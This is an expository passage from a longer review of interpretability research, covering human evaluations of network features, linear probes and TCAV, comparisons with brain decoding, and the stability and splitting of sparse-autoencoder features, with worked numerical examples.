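The evidence on sparse autoencoders is less consistent. In an exploratory test, the automated score from 2024 showed no systematic difference between units and sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a large improvement on a different automated score, which also measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature most strongly. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more coherent, their majority answer agreed with that score 79% of the time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, this score was unrelated to a score based on written descriptions.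 Whether learned features seem more interpretable may therefore depend on the test.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to text. Participants saw five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four of the passages activated the same sparse autoencoder feature, and the participant had to find the intruder. They succeeded 65% of the time over 56 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. With passages from the top tenth of each feature's activations, they succeeded 78% of the time. These figures may be too high for ordinary readers, because the only participants were Paulo and Belrose.

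### Correcting for guesses

A participant can solve the two-image task without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the weak examples include corn, and so does one of the new photographs. The participant can conclude that the unit doesn't respond to corn and pick the other photograph. In one experiment, *Local vs distributed representations* tried to prevent this by drawing the weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones, but suitable images often didn't exist.

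Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000, from which participants could learn almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

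In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found ResNet-50 slightly easier to understand than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead by about three points. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation in the same way, as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it.

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, however. Suppose that participants know the answer on a share k of trials, and on the rest they are right as often as in the control experiment, at a rate g. Their accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives:

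k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative examples | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Share of trials on which participants know the answer (k) | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The networks are practically tied under this second calculation, so the reversed ranking depends on the choice of correction. The control experiment still seriously weakens the case for the original ranking, because the baselines differ by more than twice as much as the scores did.

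### Pointing to a feature and describing it

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with their clicking and description tasks. They tested features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and process them together. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from large image collections and serve as a basis for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

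The researchers chose one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and, for each network, tested the three features that mattered most to its classification of that photograph. They did this because random sampling could have matched an important feature in one network with a trivial one in another. Participants saw a synthesised image for the feature and nine photographs that activated it strongly, each with a heatmap of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, or described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The final analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

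A heatmap of the new photograph determines the score for a click. Let p be the share of the photograph with a value no higher than at the clicked point, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value:

score = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If the average value is at the 80th percentile (m = 0.8), a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and one at the 60th scores 0.375. Clicks at random locations would average 0.35 in this case, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues intended to represent chance for every feature. The average falls further when the activity is concentrated in a smaller area, which puts features with concentrated activity at a disadvantage, although they still scored better.

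The researchers measured the plausibility and agreement of people's descriptions. Plausibility is how well a description fits the images that most strongly activate the feature, measured with CLIP, a model that can compare text with pictures. The chance level for plausibility was about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Network | Clicking score (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
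|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were less interpretable than ViT-B on all three measures. People's confidence was a poor guide to interpretability, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

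The size of the gap is uncertain. When Colin and colleagues graded the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from about six points to just over one. Some people may also have clicked correctly without understanding the feature, because someone who always clicks on the main object will often be right when the feature responds to objects. This problem is less likely to affect the descriptions, where the networks trained on labels also did better.

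### What goes with interpretability?

Colin and colleagues tested too few networks to support their conclusion that interpretability is largely independent of capability. They based it on finding no significant correlation between interpretability and any performance benchmark. But with only six networks, even a correlation of −0.48 between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy wasn't significant (p = 0.33). Zimmermann and colleagues found about the same correlation across 835 networks in 2024.

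The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels in the heatmap, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, equal values (1, 1, 1, 1) give H = (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0, and a single active pixel (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H = (2 − 1/1)/(2 − 1) = 1. Across the six networks, locality correlated at 0.91 with clicking scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

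In their 2023 data on single units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how localised a unit's activity was and how well people understood the unit. A relation would make intuitive sense, because a small active region shows people where to look.

Agreement with people about broad similarities was linked to the measures of the descriptions as well as to clicking scores. Agreement with the odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues collected had a correlation of 0.85 with both measures of the descriptions and 0.84 with clicking scores. On the second dataset, the correlations for the descriptions were about 0.6 and, as with clicking, not significant. For agreement about fine distinctions, the correlations with all three measures ranged from −0.47 to 0.26. Colin and colleagues suggest that people find a feature easier to understand if it groups things into the broad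 categories they use themselves.

Six networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 between about 0.1 and 0.98. For a correlation of 0.20, the value for clicking scores and fine distinctions on the second dataset, it runs from about −0.7 to 0.9. The study therefore can't establish that broad similarities matter more than fine ones. Even 14 observations give a wide interval. Chiaburu and colleagues compared people with a language model on 14 images and found a correlation of 0.62, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

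Colin and colleagues tested 27 correlations between interpretability and other properties of the networks, so one or two would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. After a strict correction for this, only the correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant. The networks also differ in many ways at once, so an apparent effect of locality, broad agreement with people or training on labels could be due to one of the others. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicking, but the two differ in other ways too. A better test would be to train the same network with and without that encouragement.

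### People as readers of the network

In all these experiments, the network's activations determine the right answer, and the participants' responses measure how well people understand what the network responds to. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) states this explicitly and treats interpretability as something to measure through human judgement. The procedure doesn't record how the participants themselves represent the images.

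People can easily understand what a unit responds to even if it groups things in a way they wouldn't. For example, the images that most strongly activate a unit for red and white stripes might show candy canes, barbers' poles and striped lighthouses, and almost anyone could correctly pick another image that activates it. But if the same people had to choose the odd one out among a candy cane, a lollipop and a striped lighthouse, most would probably choose the lighthouse, because the other two are sweets.

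The study by Colin and colleagues does include human representational structure, through similarity judgements, but those came from other people doing a different task. The judgements describe each network as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular feature corresponds to a property that people use. The automated score from 2024 comes closer to treating people and machines equally, because it gives the participants' task to a machine. However, it compares how people and DreamSim interpret a third system, and DreamSim's developers had already trained it to judge similarity as people do.

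## What does it show that a human concept can be read from a layer?

A researcher can also start with a human concept, such as "animal", and test whether a simple classifier can detect it in a layer's activations. Neuroscientists run the same test on brain scans, so this is one of the few methods for studying activations that work on both networks and people, although success with both is easy to overinterpret.

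### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate classifier on the activations of each layer in a network. They call these classifiers probes and compare them to thermometers at different points in the network, because they take measurements without changing its weights. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each class and turns the sums into probabilities:

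p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and softmax converts the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no concept such as "animal", one direction, w, is enough, and the probe's output is yes if w·h + b is above zero.

Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the layers of ResNet-50. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw image, 77% of the time after eight of the network's 16 blocks, and 31% of the time after the last. The later layers arrange the information about the photograph so that a simple classifier can use it, and a probe measures how well they do this. These layers can't contain more of that information than the pixels do, since the network computes them from the pixels.

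A network doesn't always have to learn such an arrangement. For handwritten digits, layers with random weights were enough to cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe learns from examples too, so a high score may come from what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. To take an invented example, "cat" might always count as a verb and "green" as a noun. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

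selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

For example, a probe that got 18 of 20 words right on the real task and 11 of 20 on the control would have a selectivity of 90 − 55 = 35 percentage points.

In the actual experiment, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

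*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A probe can memorise labels more easily if the layer clearly identifies each word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the layer.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe seems likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which intermediate states from a language model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Early states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

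### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended probes to test whether a concept affects a network's output. To test "striped", a researcher collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector (CAV). The next step is to calculate, for each photograph of a zebra, whether a small move in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

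S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, and v is the concept vector. The rest of the network computes the zebra score h from those activations, and ∇h is its derivative with respect to each activation. TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors.

Suppose a layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the derivatives for one zebra photograph are (2, −1), S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the photograph counts towards the score. If they are (1, −2) for another, S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, and it doesn't count. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs count, the score is 0.9.

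A score of 0.9 means little without a comparison, because even a random set of photographs produces a vector. If the derivatives are similar for most zebras, a meaningless vector will also score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a different set of random photographs each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. A vector for "striped" might score 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90 in three runs, while one for a meaningless concept might score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.45. In GoogLeNet, this test ruled out a result from one layer in which "dotted" had seemed important for zebras.

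Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV on networks trained on photographs with captions written into the images, where some of the captions were wrong. They estimated whether each network relied on the picture or the caption by testing it on photographs without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

The score is less reliable for concepts that have little effect on the model's output. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that it counts only the sign of S. When S is close to zero, tiny changes in the vector can flip that sign, and the score can stay unstable however many examples the researcher adds. They replace the count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls its steepness. With α = 10, values of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0.

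### Detecting something that goes with the concept

A probe may have found something that only accompanies the concept, and neither selectivity nor repeated runs can rule this out. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained two probes for each of 148 kinds of object, the second using only photographs without the object. They first trained an ordinary probe for, say, horses in ResNet-50. They then collected photographs without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other photographs without horses. On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

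Accuracy therefore can't show that a probe has captured the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from such correlates. Their evidence is that the two directions were similar (average cosine similarity 0.62). This argument is less convincing because the false positives are, by definition, photographs that lie far along the first probe's direction, so a second probe would partly recover that direction even if the first had captured the concept well.

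Concept vectors also depend on factors that have little to do with the concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites earlier findings that the vector for one concept can change with the layer, the set of examples and the concept's position in the image. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that language model probes that seem to work well on data like their training data are sometimes unreliable on other data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that simple probes for truthfulness often fit a narrow topic such as geography.

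### Present but not used

Even a probe that finds the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it. In one setting reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate.

As with single units, researchers can test use by removal, in this case of the probe's direction. Barez and colleagues give the formula:

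h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so a probe that reads only the first number gets no information. If the network's performance then falls, the information probably mattered, as long as the removal didn't damage something else. If performance stays the same, copies of the information elsewhere in the network may be hiding the effect, as they can when units are removed.

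*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe reads with what a model uses. The researchers instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about factual statements, and used a probe to read truth from one of its layers. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%), so the features only the probe relied on still had some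 effect.

Models also differ in how much they use the information that can be read from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the broader category a word belongs to could be read from four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried this information often only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

### The same classifier on a brain scan

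The fMRI counterpart of probing is called decoding. The voxel values recorded in one brain region while a volunteer views a photograph form a vector, as a layer's activations do, so a linear classifier can learn to predict from them whether the photograph shows an animal. With Hebart and colleagues' scans, a researcher could train one classifier on a volunteer's voxels and another on a network layer, using the same 8,740 photographs and labels. This would meet two of the three requirements for a direct comparison, that both systems receive the same stimuli and undergo the same analysis.

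The accuracies themselves would be hard to compare, since fMRI data are noisier and coarser than activations. But even perfect accuracy on both sides would not show that the person and the network organise the photographs alike. Here is an invented example with two numbers per picture, the first for whether it shows an animal and the second for whether it is red:

| Picture | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
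| Red parrot | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Green parrot | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red bus | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Green bus | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A threshold on the first number separates parrots from buses perfectly in both columns. But for the person, the red parrot is 1 unit away from the green parrot and 10 from the red bus, while for the network these distances are swapped. In an odd-one-out task with those three pictures, the person would pick the bus, whereas the network's distances would give the green parrot.

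The same is true in general. If we multiply every vector by a matrix A that can be undone, a linear classifier can compensate by changing its weights:

w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah)

The matrix can change which pictures are close together by stretching some directions and shrinking others, but it doesn't change which groups of pictures a linear classifier can separate. In practice, noise makes a distinction harder to detect if the matrix shrinks it far enough. A similarity score based on dot products is more sensitive to stretching, but it hides other differences.

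The researcher also chooses the concept. The classifiers for the network and the brain learn the same human labels, so they can agree on which photographs show animals even if neither the network nor the brain represents animals as a group. The classifiers may also rely on different correlates, such as fur in the network and natural backgrounds in the brain. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so the researcher does not have to choose a concept in advance. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a translation from the network's space into a space of human concepts, but they define each concept only by a set of example photographs, so their method does not measure how people arrange those concepts.

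Tests of whether a network uses a concept are hard to apply to people. Nobody can subtract a direction from a volunteer's brain activity and let the rest of the brain continue. A researcher could check whether the volunteer responds more slowly when a classifier reading the brain activity is less certain, but this would only show a correlation.

### Comparing relations between concepts

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, a paper presented at the CHI conference in 2025, examine how a network relates concepts to one another. Their method needs a hierarchy written by people, in which "oak" and "maple", for example, both belong to "tree". It assigns the network's output probabilities to the lowest level, adds them up at each higher level, and measures how much of the uncertainty disappears on the way up. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

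H = −Σ p log₂ p

If an image classifier gives 60% to oak, 20% to maple and 20% to willow, the entropy is 1.37 bits. It falls to zero at the next level of the hierarchy because all three are trees. If the classifier instead gives 60% to shark, 20% to whale and 20% to dolphin, the entropy starts at the same value. But the hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so the split becomes 60/40. The entropy falls only to 0.97 bits, which means the hierarchy accounts for 29% of the uncertainty.

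Boggust and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 groups of five. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the classifier's uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people". Among other classes, it often confused things that look alike but belong to different groups. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

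Probes for "shark" and "whale" could both succeed without revealing that the network confuses the two, so the method can detect confusion that testing one concept at a time can miss. However, it uses confusion in the outputs as a proxy for the network's internal representation, and it reveals nothing when the network is confident and correct. Merging classes never increases entropy, so even an arbitrary hierarchy would account for some of the uncertainty. Comparing the scores with those from shuffled hierarchies would show how much of the result depends on the human grouping, much as random labels do for probes.

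The method assumes that a written hierarchy can represent people's concepts. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that such a hierarchy leaves out differences between individuals, and that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A hierarchy can also contain arbitrary divisions. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two groups because each group must contain exactly five classes, so a network that confuses vehicles across the two groups may be closer to how people think than the hierarchy is.

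## Do sparse autoencoders recover the concepts people use?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so a match between those features and human concepts would mean more than a probe's success. But an SAE is also built on assumptions that influence which features it finds.

### Three features in two units

Superposition lets a layer encode more features than it has units because the features' directions don't have to be perpendicular. For example, two units can encode three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

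Suppose only the second feature is present, at strength 2. The activations are then about (−1, 1.73). (They can be negative in the parts of a language model where researchers usually train SAEs.) Both units respond, so neither one on its own reveals which feature is present. The dot product of the activations with each direction does:

(−1, 1.73)·(1, 0) = −1

(−1, 1.73)·(−0.5, 0.87) ≈ 2

(−1, 1.73)·(−0.5, −0.87) ≈ −1

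Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives (0, 2, 0), which is correct.

The method works less well when features occur together. If the first and second are both present at strength 2, the activations add up to about (1, 1.73), and the same steps give (1, 1, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0). If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0). Superposition is therefore practical only for features that rarely occur together. This is probably true of most concepts, since any one sentence or photograph involves very few of them.

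### How an SAE finds the directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions, so the SAE has to learn them. It has an encoder, which turns the activations into feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

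loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

x is the vector of activations, f lists the feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction of feature i. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the two-unit example, the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec would both be the three directions, and the b's would be zero. The autoencoder would then reconstruct the activations (−1, 1.73) perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ.

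Other versions limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to photographs of it, although the SAE had learned from text alone. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. For 82% of a sample of features, no unit in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3, which suggests that most features did not simply copy a unit. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and other image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found features for birds, roosters and swimming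 pools.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can produce rather different lists of features, so these features may not be the network's concepts.

### The features depend on the starting point

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 finding that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Lim and colleagues ran three seeds on a small language model, Pythia-70m. The share of features that recurred in all three runs was 64% with 64 features active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Many features in the 256 runs were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

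The largest test so far is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, which means an angle of no more than about 46 degrees. They also compared different kinds of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs |
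|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best had the least reproducible features. With more training, the share of TopK features that almost never recurred fell at first, then levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

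These figures may be too favourable, because both studies used the same data in the same order for every run. However, the unstable features mattered less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for their lower activity by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

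An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. A second SAE could describe the two-unit layer with the directions (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), which are the original three rotated by 60 degrees. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any old one, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features. Yet either set can represent every point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs lay in largely the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently.

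A plausible description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred from run to run, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### Attempts to make the features more stable

Several groups have proposed ways to make SAE features more consistent between training runs. In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which build each feature's direction as a weighted average of representative activations, and reported much more consistent features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs were consistent because they began with identical decoder directions, and so agreed before training started. When Brzozowski and Chung started each run from random directions, the average distance between the features of two archetypal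 SAEs fell only to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

In a second paper, *Aligned Training* (2026), the same two researchers proposed a remedy. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one in the encoder to detect it and one in the decoder to rebuild it, and ordinary training lets them diverge. Aligned training forces their dot product to equal 1, as it does in the two-unit example. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, this made the features of different runs more similar throughout training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead restrains the SAE's weights, and uses a stricter test of agreement that requires both directions of a feature to match.

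Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several times as much computation, although Lim and colleagues found that properties of a single run predict fairly well which features will recur.

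A more consistent method would make it easier to compare results between laboratories, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the features identified, because a method can produce the same error every time.

### Broad features split

Researchers also choose how many features an SAE has. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, with about a million features, one feature stood for San Francisco. The SAE with four million had two San Francisco features, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each for something more specific. Whether a concept had its own feature also depended on how often the training text mentioned it. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

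The absence of a sparse autoencoder feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The model could also represent a place by combining more general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that much of the splitting comes from the loss and is weak evidence about the network. For example, suppose a layer represents an animal as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so a dog is (1, 1). An SAE with those two directions represents a dog with both features at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with (1, 0) for animals and (0.71, 0.71) for dogs uses only the second feature, at strength 1.41, so its penalty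 is 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the dog perfectly, so training favors the second SAE, whose "animal" feature is off whenever the animal is a dog.

Researchers call this absorption. Dorrell proves a general version for an idealised SAE, in which no feature at the optimum turns on only when another is active. He also shows that as the dictionary grows, its categories would become finer until each direction in the data had its own feature. Real SAEs have a limited encoder and may not reach that optimum, but TopK training also favours merging features, because each merger frees one of the k places for active features.

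People still think of a dog as an animal after they have recognised it as a dog. If an SAE's "animal" feature doesn't activate for dogs, the network may have an odd concept of animals, or the sparsity penalty used to train the SAE may be responsible.

### Concepts that vary by degree

Some concepts, such as temperature and colour, have values that shade into one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents several of them. The activations for days of the week formed a ring, and those for colours formed a curved surface. Such shapes are called manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from one value towards another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly too, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

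Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found that none consistently captured a ring compactly, which would take only a few features that together span its plane. The SAEs covered each shape with many partly redundant features, most of which responded to only a stretch of it. On the manifold for years, some features responded to a particular last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

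Someone who examined these features one at a time might conclude that the model has several unrelated concepts of time. Dividing a ring into separate features might also explain some of the instability between seeds, because the ring can be divided in many ways.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to group the features that make up a concept, based on which ones tend to be active together and which exclude one another. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the groups. Still, the results suggest that a group of features is often a better candidate for a human concept than a single feature.

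### Features and an expert dictionary of meaning

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, carried out the most detailed comparison with human concepts. They first set two standards for a good set of features. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains:

fidelity = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m is a vector of activations, m̂ is its reconstruction and m̄ is the average vector.

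Stability, in their sense, has nothing to do with seeds. It measures how far the features in a single SAE can be told apart, even in combination. The two-unit example fails this test if features can have negative strengths, as they can in Hu and colleagues' SAE. The first two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the third direction with its sign reversed. Activations of (0.5, 0.87) could therefore mean that the first two features are present or that the third is at strength −1. To exclude such ambiguity, it is enough that

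μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

where K is the largest number of features active at once and μ is the greatest overlap between any two directions. If K is 2, the overlap has to be below 1/3, and in the example it is 0.5. (Hu and colleagues use an adjusted dot product, but the example fails with that too.) If K is 10, the limit is about 0.05. Few real SAEs satisfy this in every case, so the stability score is the highest percentile of overlap and activity at which the condition still holds.

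Hu and colleagues' SAE, called BiJumpReLU, has separate thresholds for positive and negative strengths. These are the average scores over six layers of Gemma 2 2B, on text from Wikipedia:

| Kind of SAE | Fidelity (out of 100) | Stability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.46 | 85.58 |
| TopK | 88.68 | 39.34 |
| JumpReLU | 94.91 | 98.41 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.25 | 99.78 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thresholds can provably recover features exactly if the activations are sparse mixtures of sufficiently distinct features. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Two SAEs could both score 99.78 and still contain different features.

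For the human side they used HowNet, a database in which experts describe the meanings of words with a fixed set of small units called sememes. About 123,000 English entries went through three language models, with an SAE at every layer. For each sememe, the researchers searched for the feature whose active words best matched the words that the experts had given that sememe. They measured the match with the F1 score:

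F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's words that have the sememe, and recall is the share of the sememe's words that activate the feature. Suppose 100 words have a sememe, and a feature is active for 50 words, 40 of which have it. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. If a second feature is active for 40 other words, 35 of which have the sememe, the two features together cover 75 of the 100 words with 15 mistakes, and F1 rises to 0.79.

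Only about 1% of sememes matched a single feature almost completely. Most needed more than six features, usually from different layers, and these combinations matched far better than the best single feature. Hu and colleagues conclude that features are finer components from which the models build human concepts. That is possible, but feature splitting would produce the same pattern. If splitting is the cause, the number of features per sememe would depend on the size of the SAE as well as on the model.

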